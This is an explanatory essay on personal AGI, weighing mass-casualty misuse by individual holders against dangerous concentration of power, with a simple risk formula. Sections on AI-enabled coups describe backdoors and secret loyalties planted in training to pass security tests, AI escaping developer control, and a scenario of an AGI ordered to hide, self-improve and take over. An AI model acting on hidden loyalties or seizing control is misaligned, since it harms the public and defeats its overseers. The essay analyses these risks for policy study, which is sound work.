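# Personal AGI and unequal power: the risk of mass-casualty misuse and how to manage it

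## What a personal AGI is and whom it gives power over

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a skilled human at most intellectual work, such as writing software, analysing data or planning a project. A personal AGI is an AGI that acts on one person's instructions. The holder of a powerful AI system is the person, company or state whose instructions it follows. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, adopted the aim of giving a personal AGI to everyone on Earth.

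Critics of personal AGI fear that a single holder might use it to kill very many people, and that if only some people have it, they might gain dangerous power over everyone else. Measures against the first danger can worsen the second, because whoever keeps strong systems away from would-be killers also decides who gets to have them.

### What counts as AGI, and how close present systems are

Researchers define AGI at different levels of capability, which affects how much a holder could do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) plan for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a much stronger AGI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans, and they assume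 for the sake of argument that it could dominate humanity.

A system at the level of one skilled human falls well short of that, so conclusions about the stronger kind do not automatically apply to it. But the strength of a personal AGI depends on how many copies its holder can run as well as on how capable each copy is. With enough computing power, a holder can run many copies at once, which is more like having a staff than an assistant. Shah and colleagues note that automating current human abilities, at much larger scale and speed, could give results beyond what humans accomplish.

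People disagree about whether AGI already exists. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked for a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI has become a marketing term. Test results are more informative than the label. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that are all solvable by humans, the best system scored under 1 per cent in March 2026. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scored Astra at 62.7 per cent with its standard test software and 99.9 per cent with software that uses features designed by OpenAI. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra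 is AGI. METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can finish, reported in May that one Anthropic model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled human at least 16 hours. It cautioned that its tasks cannot reliably measure performance beyond that length. The best systems are therefore near the level of a skilled professional on self-contained computer work. But finishing such tasks half the time is not the same as doing a professional's job, and neither result comes near the standard that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung set.

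### OpenAI's plan and its origins in 2015

The aim of giving everyone a personal AGI comes from *Built for broad benefit*, a plan that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 8 June 2026. Altman and Pachocki (2026) name three goals for the company: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They don't define "personal AGI", but they want people to benefit from the technology "in whatever way they choose".

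Their case is partly about prosperity, with rural electrification as the model, and partly about safety. They argue that widely shared power makes societies resilient, whereas concentrating it makes them fragile. If more people have capable systems, more people can help build what they call AI resilience, meaning the organisations, systems and individuals that help a society anticipate, withstand and recover from disruptions that AI causes. Their example is the car, which became broadly beneficial once societies had introduced seat belts, crash testing, traffic laws and driving licences.

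Altman and Pachocki's comparison with driving is less reassuring than they intend. Seat belts and traffic laws work largely because most drivers want to arrive alive and because one driver can do only so much harm. Those facts don't show what would happen if someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible had a personal AGI. Driving also requires a licence, which is a restriction on access. Altman and Pachocki do favour another kind of limit, an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary so that resilience and safety can keep pace.

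OpenAI has believed since its founding that wide distribution is the safer course. It began as a non-profit, and its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". That is the current wording on OpenAI's website, but the press release reproduced the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) has "as is possible safely", as does the passage in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day later. The missing "safely" matters because the widest safe distribution may be much narrower than the widest possible one. The founders were already considering harmful use, and wrote that human-level AI could do damage hard to imagine "if built or used incorrectly".

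In an interview about the new project, Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair with Altman, called giving AI to as many people as possible "the best defense against the misuse of AI" (quoted in Shakirov, 2016, *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem*). He reasoned that if everyone has AI powers, no person or small group can have an AI superpower. Altman expected that whatever the group developed would be available to everyone.

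Musk's reason supports a weaker claim than the one he makes. If everyone has a comparable system, then almost by definition nobody is far more powerful than the rest. But someone could still do terrible harm unless the many well-meaning holders can stop a malicious one, deter him, or survive what he does.

Altman still talks mostly about the risk that a few people will hold power over everyone else. In August 2026 he warned of a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In an interview with Vanity Fair, which the Polish site Spider's Web reported in *Szef OpenAI mówi o sobie jak o zbawcy ludzkości* (2026), he rejected the idea that a few specialists should act as "benevolent dictators" over everyone else's access. He described two extremes to avoid, an accident in which AI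 escapes control and an excessive concentration of AI capability in few hands. Neither includes a massacre by an ordinary customer. He did address harmful use in the same interview, predicting a wave of cybersecurity problems from open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. He supports such models anyway, because he expects wide access to do far more good than harm.

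OpenAI further qualified its position around 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch. The Free Press Journal reported in *ChatGPT Turns 4* that an essay credited to Altman, Brockman and the company proposed adjustable limits on how smart superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. These limits would restrain the strongest systems but would not determine what one person may do with a system below the limit.

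### Why an obedient system makes misuse possible

A holder can turn an AI system against other people only if the system does more or less what he wants. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained the relevant property on the podcast AXRP (2021): a system is intent-aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". The definition concerns the system's aim and leaves its skill aside. An intent-aligned assistant may misread a request or order the wrong part. Better information would make it a better assistant without making it any more aligned. ("Trying" is a loose word when the subject is a machine, and researchers have no agreed way to make it exact.)

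The definition also leaves out everyone except the person giving the instructions. A system that helps a nurse plan a vaccination round and one that helps a murderer plan a massacre are equally intent-aligned if each tries to do what its user wants.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung start from the premise that an aligned AGI pursues the goals of the humans who direct it. If those goals are thoughtless or malicious, the system will work towards bad outcomes as effectively as it works towards good ones for other people. An operator cannot carry out a deliberate plan, such as establishing a dictatorship, with a system that does not reliably follow his instructions. Misuse, meaning harm that the user intends, therefore requires some degree of alignment, and making systems more obedient makes them more useful to people who mean harm.

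A developer can train a personal AGI to refuse some requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment need not increase the risk of misuse in principle, though they argue that many current techniques plausibly do. Alignment can avoid increasing the risk because they define it by what "designers/users" want, and the two can want different things. A company might build a personal AGI that obeys its holder except on a short list of forbidden matters, where it obeys the company. Commercial chatbots already work roughly this way. This arrangement makes the system somewhat less personal and leaves the company deciding what everyone else may do.

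Misuse is a different danger from the one much of the AGI literature discusses, in which the system itself acts against the people who built it or use it. The standard argument for that danger is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to seek power, and humans might stand in its way. Philosophers dispute whether the usefulness of power makes it worth seizing without limit. The argument that misuse is a danger does not depend on that claim, or on a theory of what goals a machine might acquire in training, because a person supplies the bad goal.

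Shah and colleagues separate four sources of harm by asking who, if anyone, is the adversary:

- In misuse it is the user.
- In misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes have no adversary: an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, so that correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

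Real cases can mix these. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. The division is still useful because the remedies differ. Vetting customers doesn't stop a system from deceiving its own developer, and even a perfectly loyal system could help a customer who wants to poison a city.

In the DeepMind scheme, Shah and colleagues count as misuse only what a user does against the developer's intent. That definition suits a company writing rules for its customers, but it leaves out the company's own leaders and any government that builds a system for itself. Defining misuse as any harm the human user intends would include both groups, which are likely to have the strongest systems.

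### How many deaths count as mass casualties

California law sets a fairly low threshold for catastrophic risk from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), called it the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced models. *California SB 53* (2025, AGORA's copy) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of the bill set the number of people at 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

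The definition also covers only certain kinds of incident. Expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon qualifies, and so does a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder or another listed crime if a human had done it, qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore seems to exclude an AI-assisted cyberattack that a person directs closely from start to finish, although that is a clearer case of misuse.

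Two of the law's exclusions bear on personal AGI. The law disregards information from a model if people can find it in substantially similar form elsewhere. In effect, the lawmakers were concerned with uplift, which is how much more likely or able a person is to complete a harmful task with AI than with other tools. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so one very powerful kind of holder is largely exempt.

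*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on technologies that could let small groups devastate civilisation, uses a much higher threshold of 15 per cent of the world population killed. That is now about 1.2 billion people, more than 20 million times the number in the Californian law. An attack that killed 5,000 people would pass the law's threshold a hundred times over but fall far short of Bostrom's. Evidence that AI could help someone to kill thousands is therefore weak evidence that anyone could kill more than a billion, which would probably require a weapon that spreads by itself or an attack on systems that whole populations depend on.

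### Two power gaps and three ways to distribute the systems

A power gap is the difference in what two parties can do to each other because one of them has a stronger AI system. One gap is between a holder and the people he could attack. It matters when he intends harm, and its size is the number of them he could kill before anyone stopped him. Another is between holders as a group and everyone without a comparable system. Holders could harm the rest without attacking them, by outbidding, outmanoeuvring or misleading them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that holders might take control covertly or manipulate populations into accepting them as leaders.

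How wide the gaps are depends on how many people hold a personal AGI. With one holder, the two gaps coincide, because everyone else is both someone he could attack and someone without a comparable system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the result an unparalleled concentration of power and doubt that any human could be trusted with it. Others would have only one person to watch, but none of them could make him stop.

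A few holders, whether companies or states, can restrain one another to some extent. They can also collude or fight, and the rest of humanity has little say in either. Something like this already exists on a small scale. Spider's Web reported that OpenAI decided a successor to Astra was too risky to release in the form it had planned. The decision may well have been right, but it widened the gap between the company and the public, because OpenAI now has a model that its customers do not.

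If nearly everyone has a personal AGI, few people are at a disadvantage for lacking one. Power could still be unequal, because a company could run a million copies while a customer runs one, and a company that hosts everyone's personal AGI could presumably switch it off. OpenAI's plan includes both a personal AGI for each person and an automated researcher for the company itself.

Equal access does not guarantee safety from attack either. That depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how the resources needed to attack, and the chance of success, compare with those for preventing or surviving an attack. An attacker chooses the time and the method, while his victims need protection that is already in place. A personal AGI's explanation of an epidemic does not make its holder immune. Wide access may help defenders enough to make up for this, but it would also help people who have so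 far been held back by a lack of skill. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about this group and argues that AI could give people with the motive to kill on a large scale the ability to do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the related point that if many people have access to the more powerful AGI they consider, any one of them could try to use it to subjugate the others.

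## Why one attacker among many holders could be enough

If a billion people hold a personal AGI, nearly all of them will use it for work, study and entertainment. But in a large enough population, someone will want to commit mass murder, even if that wish is extremely rare. If the AI makes mass murder feasible, everyone else's good behaviour won't undo the harm that one person does. Writers made this argument about biotechnology and nanotechnology long before capable AI systems existed.

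### Joy on knowledge as a weapon

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, made a famous early version of this argument in the Wired magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He wrote that in the twentieth century, nuclear weapons required raw materials that hardly anyone could get and information that governments guarded closely, while chemical and biological weapons tended to require large programmes. Joy thought that in the twenty-first century, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither rare materials nor big facilities, so knowledge would be enough. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

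Self-replication made the prospect worse because an engineered organism can copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once, so one person could do harm far out of proportion to his resources. Joy was thinking partly of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and wrote, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years.

Joy expected progress too soon. He thought a breakthrough that would make "assemblers" possible, machines that build things at the molecular level, was quite likely within 20 years. After 26 years, nobody has built one. He also overstated what knowledge can do alone. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, believed anyone who had the plutonium could easily make a crude bomb. Cities are protected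 from such a bomb because plutonium is scarce, and an AI system that explains physics doesn't change that. Joy's argument is therefore strongest where materials are easy to get and the main obstacle is skill.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the present condition, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have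 very varied motives. A few people would help to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, and Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to make one from glass, metal and a battery. A government might ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. It might also confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Many cities would be destroyed by nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen. In his optimistic version, the survivors abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance.

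Bostrom would say that such a world has a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. Greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of use, and vice versa. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year. Most cities would probably escape, and Bostrom doubts that this would count as a Type-1 vulnerability. But if the same five people could spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. A bomb that destroys one city would also count if it were so easy to make that hundreds of people each used one.

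A single attacker can therefore devastate civilisation only if one attack can spread or cascade very widely. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Amodei on skill and motive

Neither Joy nor Bostrom explains why a general-purpose AI assistant would be the dangerous invention. Amodei gives a reason in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which quotes Joy at length but rejects Joy's remedy of giving up whole areas of technology.

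Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose. Such a person seldom wants to kill strangers. A "disturbed loner" may want to, but lacks the skill for anything beyond a shooting. Amodei names a few exceptions, including Kaczynski and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and argues that they became notorious because they were so unusual.

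AI could give a loner a virologist's ability without the virologist's reasons to refrain from an attack. A virologist spends years training among teachers and colleagues and ends up with a profession to protect, while a person who rents an AI system needs only an account. Amodei fears a system that goes beyond reciting facts and coaches an average person through a complicated process for weeks or months, helping whenever something goes wrong, much as technical support does with a computer.

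Amodei's argument about loners would apply to a personal AGI that knew as much as a competent virologist, taught patiently and did not refuse. The "powerful AI" in his essay is well above that level, smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's argument. He answers that this is a selection effect, because the people who succeed at a hard attack will be able ones, even if able people in general are the least inclined to try. He predicts that once AI removes the limits on ability, many less able people will start to attack, as they already do with crimes that take little skill. His answer is sound as far as it goes, because we cannot tell from a list of successful attackers how many other people had the motive but lacked the skill. For the same reason, the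 list cannot be used as evidence that there are many such people, as his prediction assumes.

### The arithmetic of many holders

A short formula shows how the parts of the argument fit together. Let N be the number of holders, r the yearly rate of serious attempts per holder, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then

L = N × r × s

Each holder has a tiny chance, r × s, of carrying out a successful attack in a given year. If holders act independently, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − rs)^N, which is very close to e^(−L). The chance of at least one success is therefore about 1 − e^(−L) in a year, and about 1 − e^(−10L) in ten years if nothing changes.

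Take some purely illustrative inputs, which nobody has measured:

- N is 1 billion holders.
- r is 1 in 100 million, which gives ten serious attempts a year worldwide.
- s is 1 per cent.

L is then 0.1, or one successful attack every ten years on average. The chance of at least one successful attack is about 9.5 per cent in a year and 63 per cent in ten years. If safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, L falls to 0.01 and the ten-year chance falls to about 9.5 per cent, the same as the one-year chance without safeguards.

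*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses essentially the same formula to estimate how long civilisations last. If E people or groups each have a yearly probability P of ending civilisation, the chance that it survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by E × P. In the example above, E is N and P is r × s, so the median wait for a first success is about 7 years without safeguards and 70 with them.

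Sotos also shows that there can be a near-term danger even when the median survival time is long. If a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilisation, the median survival time is about 700 years, but the chance of disaster within ten years is 1 per cent. He doubts that human nature would permit a much lower chance per person.

### The number of holders and the rate of attempts

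To estimate how many people might be able to use a future biological weapon, Sotos counted the people named on scientific papers about genetic techniques. He found about 1.56 million names in the eight years to 2015, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He acknowledges that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. If those 180,000 people had an even chance of success per attempt and made attempts at the same rate as in the example, L would be 0.0009 and the ten-year chance would be about 0.9 per cent. A billion amateurs who succeed once in a hundred attempts are much more dangerous than 180,000 experts who succeed half the time, if both groups are equally inclined to try.

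However, the number of holders would take time to reach a billion. The risk depends on total holder-years, which is the number of holders in each year added up over the period. If a million people had a personal AGI in the first year and the number doubled every year, the total after ten years would be about 1 billion holder-years, compared with 10 billion in the example. The ten-year chance would be about 9.7 per cent instead of 63 per cent, and half of the holder-years would fall in the final year.

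More holders also means more defenders, as Musk argued when he helped to found OpenAI. In the formula, defenders reduce L only by lowering the success chance s or discouraging attempts. If the number of holders N grows tenfold and r stays the same, defenders have to cut s to a tenth of its former value to keep L unchanged.

Nobody knows r. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that punishment cannot deter, which would mean more than 1,000 among a billion holders. The example's ten attempts a year would require about one in a hundred of them to act each year. If all 1,000 acted in the same year, L would be 10 and at least one success would be almost certain. Bostrom bases this figure on a general observation about how varied people are, not on a survey or count, so the true number could be far higher or lower.

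The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. Amodei points out that murderers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, though no change in technology explains the shift. If would-be attackers ignored AI-assisted methods until one of them succeeded, r might be close to zero for years and then jump. For a given average, such clustering lowers the chance of at least one success but raises the chance of several. For example, if the expected number of successes in a decade is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average is still 1, but the chance of at least one is 43 per cent rather than 63.

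### Whether attackers would want to do it and keep going

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is one he has rarely heard: individual mass murderers won't necessarily choose a biological attack just because it is possible. Such an attack could well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't fit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. It might also take months of careful work, even with an AI system as guide, and most individual mass murderers are disturbed people who may not have the patience.

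Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Disturbed people's motives can change for no apparent reason, and some attackers have already used language models, though not for biology. Ideologically motivated terrorists are often patient. Advances in biology might also allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would attract murderers who now see no use for a plague. However rare the motive is, he says, it "only has to materialize once".

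The last point is weaker than it sounds, because it depends heavily on how rare the motive is. If only one holder in 10 billion made a serious attempt each year, a billion holders would make an average of one attempt a decade, and at a success chance of 1 per cent the ten-year risk would be about 1 per cent. Amodei's own forecast is also more cautious than the phrase suggests. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years.

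The objection also exposes a trap in the formula, because s has to be the success chance of the people who actually try. The average holder's chance may be quite different. When holders differ, the correct method is to multiply each person's rate of attempts by that person's chance of success and then add up the results. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, a later paper on the same model, gives a convenient way to do this: *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) counts a person who is twice as likely to end civilisation as two ordinary people. The total can also be written as

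L = N × (average r × average s + covariance of r and s)

The covariance is negative if the people most inclined to attack are the least able to finish.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that 1 per cent of the billion holders would always succeed in an attack if they tried, while the other 99 per cent would always give up. The average chance of success is still 1 per cent. Every row of the table still assumes ten attempts a year worldwide, and the rows differ only in who makes them.

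| How often persistent holders try, compared with the average holder | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as often | 0.01 | 9.5 per cent |
| Equally often | 0.1 | 63 per cent |
| Ten times as often | 1 | Over 99.9 per cent |

The first row resembles the world as Amodei describes it today, where murderous people seldom have the necessary discipline. This mismatch between motive and discipline protects everyone else as effectively as safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten. If an AI system gave the other 990 million holders a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, they would add about 0.1 successes a year, because they make nearly all the attempts. The chance of at least one success in ten years would then rise from 9.5 to 67 per cent. The last row would apply if most attempts came from patient, ideologically committed people.

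Much of the risk therefore depends on whether AI can supply persistence as well as skill. Someone using a chatbot that answers questions has to come back every day and do the next step. Someone using a personal AGI that plans the project, tracks what remains and works for days unsupervised would need less persistence. The user would still have to do any physical work or find someone else to do it, and an impatient person could give up at that point.

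### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups. In his November 2018 Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he noted that many people in the technology industry believe individuals can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and computer hacking. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

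Hanson quotes two other writers in support. Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, plotted an index of weapon lethality and found that it rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

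These observations are evidence against any claim that individuals have grown steadily more destructive. They are weaker evidence against Bostrom, because his black ball could appear without a trend leading up to it. Nielsen's example is William Leahy, the most senior American military officer in 1945, who claimed expertise in explosives and predicted that the atomic bomb would never work. His experience with earlier explosives gave him no basis for predicting whether a fission bomb would work.

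Nielsen argues that people seldom find new weapons by accident and instead find them by using a better understanding of nature to direct the search. The fact that nobody has yet stumbled on an easy way to destroy civilisation is therefore weak evidence about what a well-informed search would find. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, where fire is unknown. Its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until they had learned enough chemistry to start one, and it could then sweep across the planet.

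A thought experiment can't show that anything similar is possible on Earth. Nielsen describes the rough opposite of Bostrom's view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such near-inevitable ruin is extremely unlikely even if policing and government stay as they are. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range with many positions in between.

Sandberg's remark about support teams is the most relevant to personal AGI. If small groups have done limited damage because the worst weapons take many specialists, then a system that can stand in for specialists removes part of that limit, and the historical record comes from a time when the limit still held. But the system would replace only the team's intellectual work, not the people who handle materials and operate equipment.

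Hanson also worries that policies designed around unlikely catastrophes may turn out badly, just as lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law". For every extreme scenario that calls for more government control, someone can describe another in which the control itself is the disaster. He thinks Bostrom should have looked as hard for new dangers in stronger government as for new reasons to want it.

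### Changing how many people want to attack

In the formula, halving the number of people who want to attack halves L, but Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. It might take one or many thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude (factor of ten) as about equally likely. Halving the residual then saves civilisation only if the number required lies between half the original residual and the whole of it. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, halving the residual changes the outcome in 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

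The uncertainty about L also makes it unclear how much safeguards would help. In the worked example, stopping nine attempts in ten lowers the ten-year chance from 63 to 9.5 per cent because L starts at 0.1. If L started at 10, the same safeguards would still leave one successful attack a year on average. If it started at 0.0001, there would be little risk to remove. Safeguards of a given strength lower the chance of an attack most when L is in the middle of the range, and nobody has shown that the true value lies there.

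In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković says Bostrom pays too little attention to the people in the residual. Its membership can change, and Ćirković wants researchers to find out which experiences make someone a member. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them, both followers who absorb its contempt for life and victims who come to hate humanity. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković believes deradicalising even some of these people would gain time. He relies on the novel and on scholarship about totalitarian movements, and offers no data on attackers, so his suggestion is a hypothesis for others to test.

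Ćirković warns that heavier surveillance and policing could lead towards totalitarianism and radicalise more people, which would then seem to justify more surveillance. If he is right, r partly depends on what governments do to reduce s. In the worked example, if monitoring stopped nine attempts in ten but also tripled the number of attempts, the ten-year chance would be about 26 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if the number of attempts had stayed the same.

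## Why a world with only a few holders is also dangerous

Restricting personal AGI to a few holders would keep it away from nearly everyone who wants to commit mass murder. But those few would no longer need other people's cooperation, a need that limits what rulers can do today. And if the holders feared one another, each might have a reason to attack first.

### What rulers need other people for

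A dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials to read letters and arrest opponents, and some of them will refuse if he asks for something bad enough. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Amodei argues that autocracies can only be so repressive because they need people to carry out orders, and that AI would remove this limit.

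Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff, but AI has already started to change that. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance with AI. The paper adds that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices that existed before it and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

Amodei worries most about four uses of much stronger AI systems. Swarms of autonomous armed drones could defeat a foreign army or follow every citizen of the country that controls them. Surveillance systems could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. An AI companion that had known someone for years could gradually change that person's opinions. And a ruler could get expert advice on strategy from an AI, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck".

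Amodei has in mind millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate. However, a ruler could replace his officials with enough copies of a system only as capable as a competent official, since most of his staff are not geniuses. To replace soldiers, he would also have to build large numbers of drones or robots.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors that might abuse powerful AI, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He includes democracies because their safeguards against turning an army on its own people could fail if very few people are needed to operate the army. He admits that listing AI companies is awkward for the head of one. These companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they understand the systems best, and some have daily contact with hundreds of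 millions of users.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

One route to a coup is to replace people with AI systems that are loyal to a single leader. A president or general who commanded a largely automated army would not have to win over any officers first. He could prepare openly, since each replacement might look like ordinary modernisation. The plan would fail if the systems put the law above their commander's orders.

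Another danger is secret loyalty. Someone at an AI company could train systems to pass every security test and later act on his behalf, once the armed forces had deployed them. He would need no military rank and few accomplices. If those systems then helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise a related possibility, a "backdoor" that someone inserts during training and that the AGI itself cannot detect.

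The remaining route is exclusive access: the leaders of an AI project, or the officials who oversee it, could keep its best systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design. They could build up power for some time before doing anything that looked like a coup. They could also combine routes by using their access to build hidden loyalties into military systems.

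An outside enemy could also take control of an automated army by hacking it, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, whereas bombing would only destroy the army. The paper also describes a slower, economic route to power, in which a leading country or company uses a temporary advantage to claim unexploited resources and so makes its dominance permanent.

All of this is extrapolation, since nobody has yet staged a coup with AI labour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power alone does not establish that a catastrophe will follow. One also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail. The coup argument offers an explanation. A court ruling or an election result restrains a ruler only if people who can use force will act on it, and a ruler with AI labour would no longer depend on such people. The argument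 is weaker at explaining how a country would come to hand over so much of its army and administration without keeping any independent control.

### Herd's argument that obedient AGI could still end in disaster

A coup would give someone control of one country, but other countries might have comparable systems. In the essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, argues that rivalry between holders could lead to extinction or permanent dystopia even if every system did exactly as its holder asked.

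He argues that the first AGIs will probably follow orders, because the people in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. In his view, systems that follow instructions also seem easier to build than ones with good values of their own.

Next, the first holder fails to stop others from getting AGI. Stopping them would take what AI safety writers call a pivotal act, a drastic intervention that prevents rival projects from succeeding. Herd expects AI to improve fairly slowly, so an early system would have to sabotage other projects by hacking and then monitor the world for new ones. The attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war, and the holder might not dare to try.

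AGI therefore spreads to more and more holders. Their systems soon become capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each version designs a better one. Eventually someone orders his AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd thinks the first to attack would probably win, which favours vicious holders over those who hope for peace.

Herd's claim that nobody would stop the spread is doubtful, and he revised it two days after publishing the essay. He added that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. That would prevent a war among many holders, but only because one group had seized power over the others. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argues that the case for forcibly shutting down all other projects is flawed and harms the institutions that believe it. One likely harm is that rivals would have a reason to act first against a company known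 to favour such a plan.

The last step needs a system much stronger than a skilled human. A personal AGI at that level could not secretly improve itself into an unbeatable weapon without a lot of computing power and equipment, which other people might notice. Herd answers that advances in robotics would allow hidden factories that copy themselves, but he does not estimate how long they would take to build or how easily others could find them.

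Herd thinks a handful of systems controlled by a few governments could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely. The closest precedent he offers is nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have and which the world has survived so far. He hopes the first holders will be frightened enough to declare a worldwide moratorium on AGI and share the benefits of their own systems.

### When attackers have the advantage

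Herd cites an essay by Eli Tyre, *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, that sets out the conditions for a pivotal act to be necessary. Tyre was mainly concerned with hostile AI systems, but the same conditions bear on hostile people who have obedient ones. There must be some form of conflict that meets both of these conditions:

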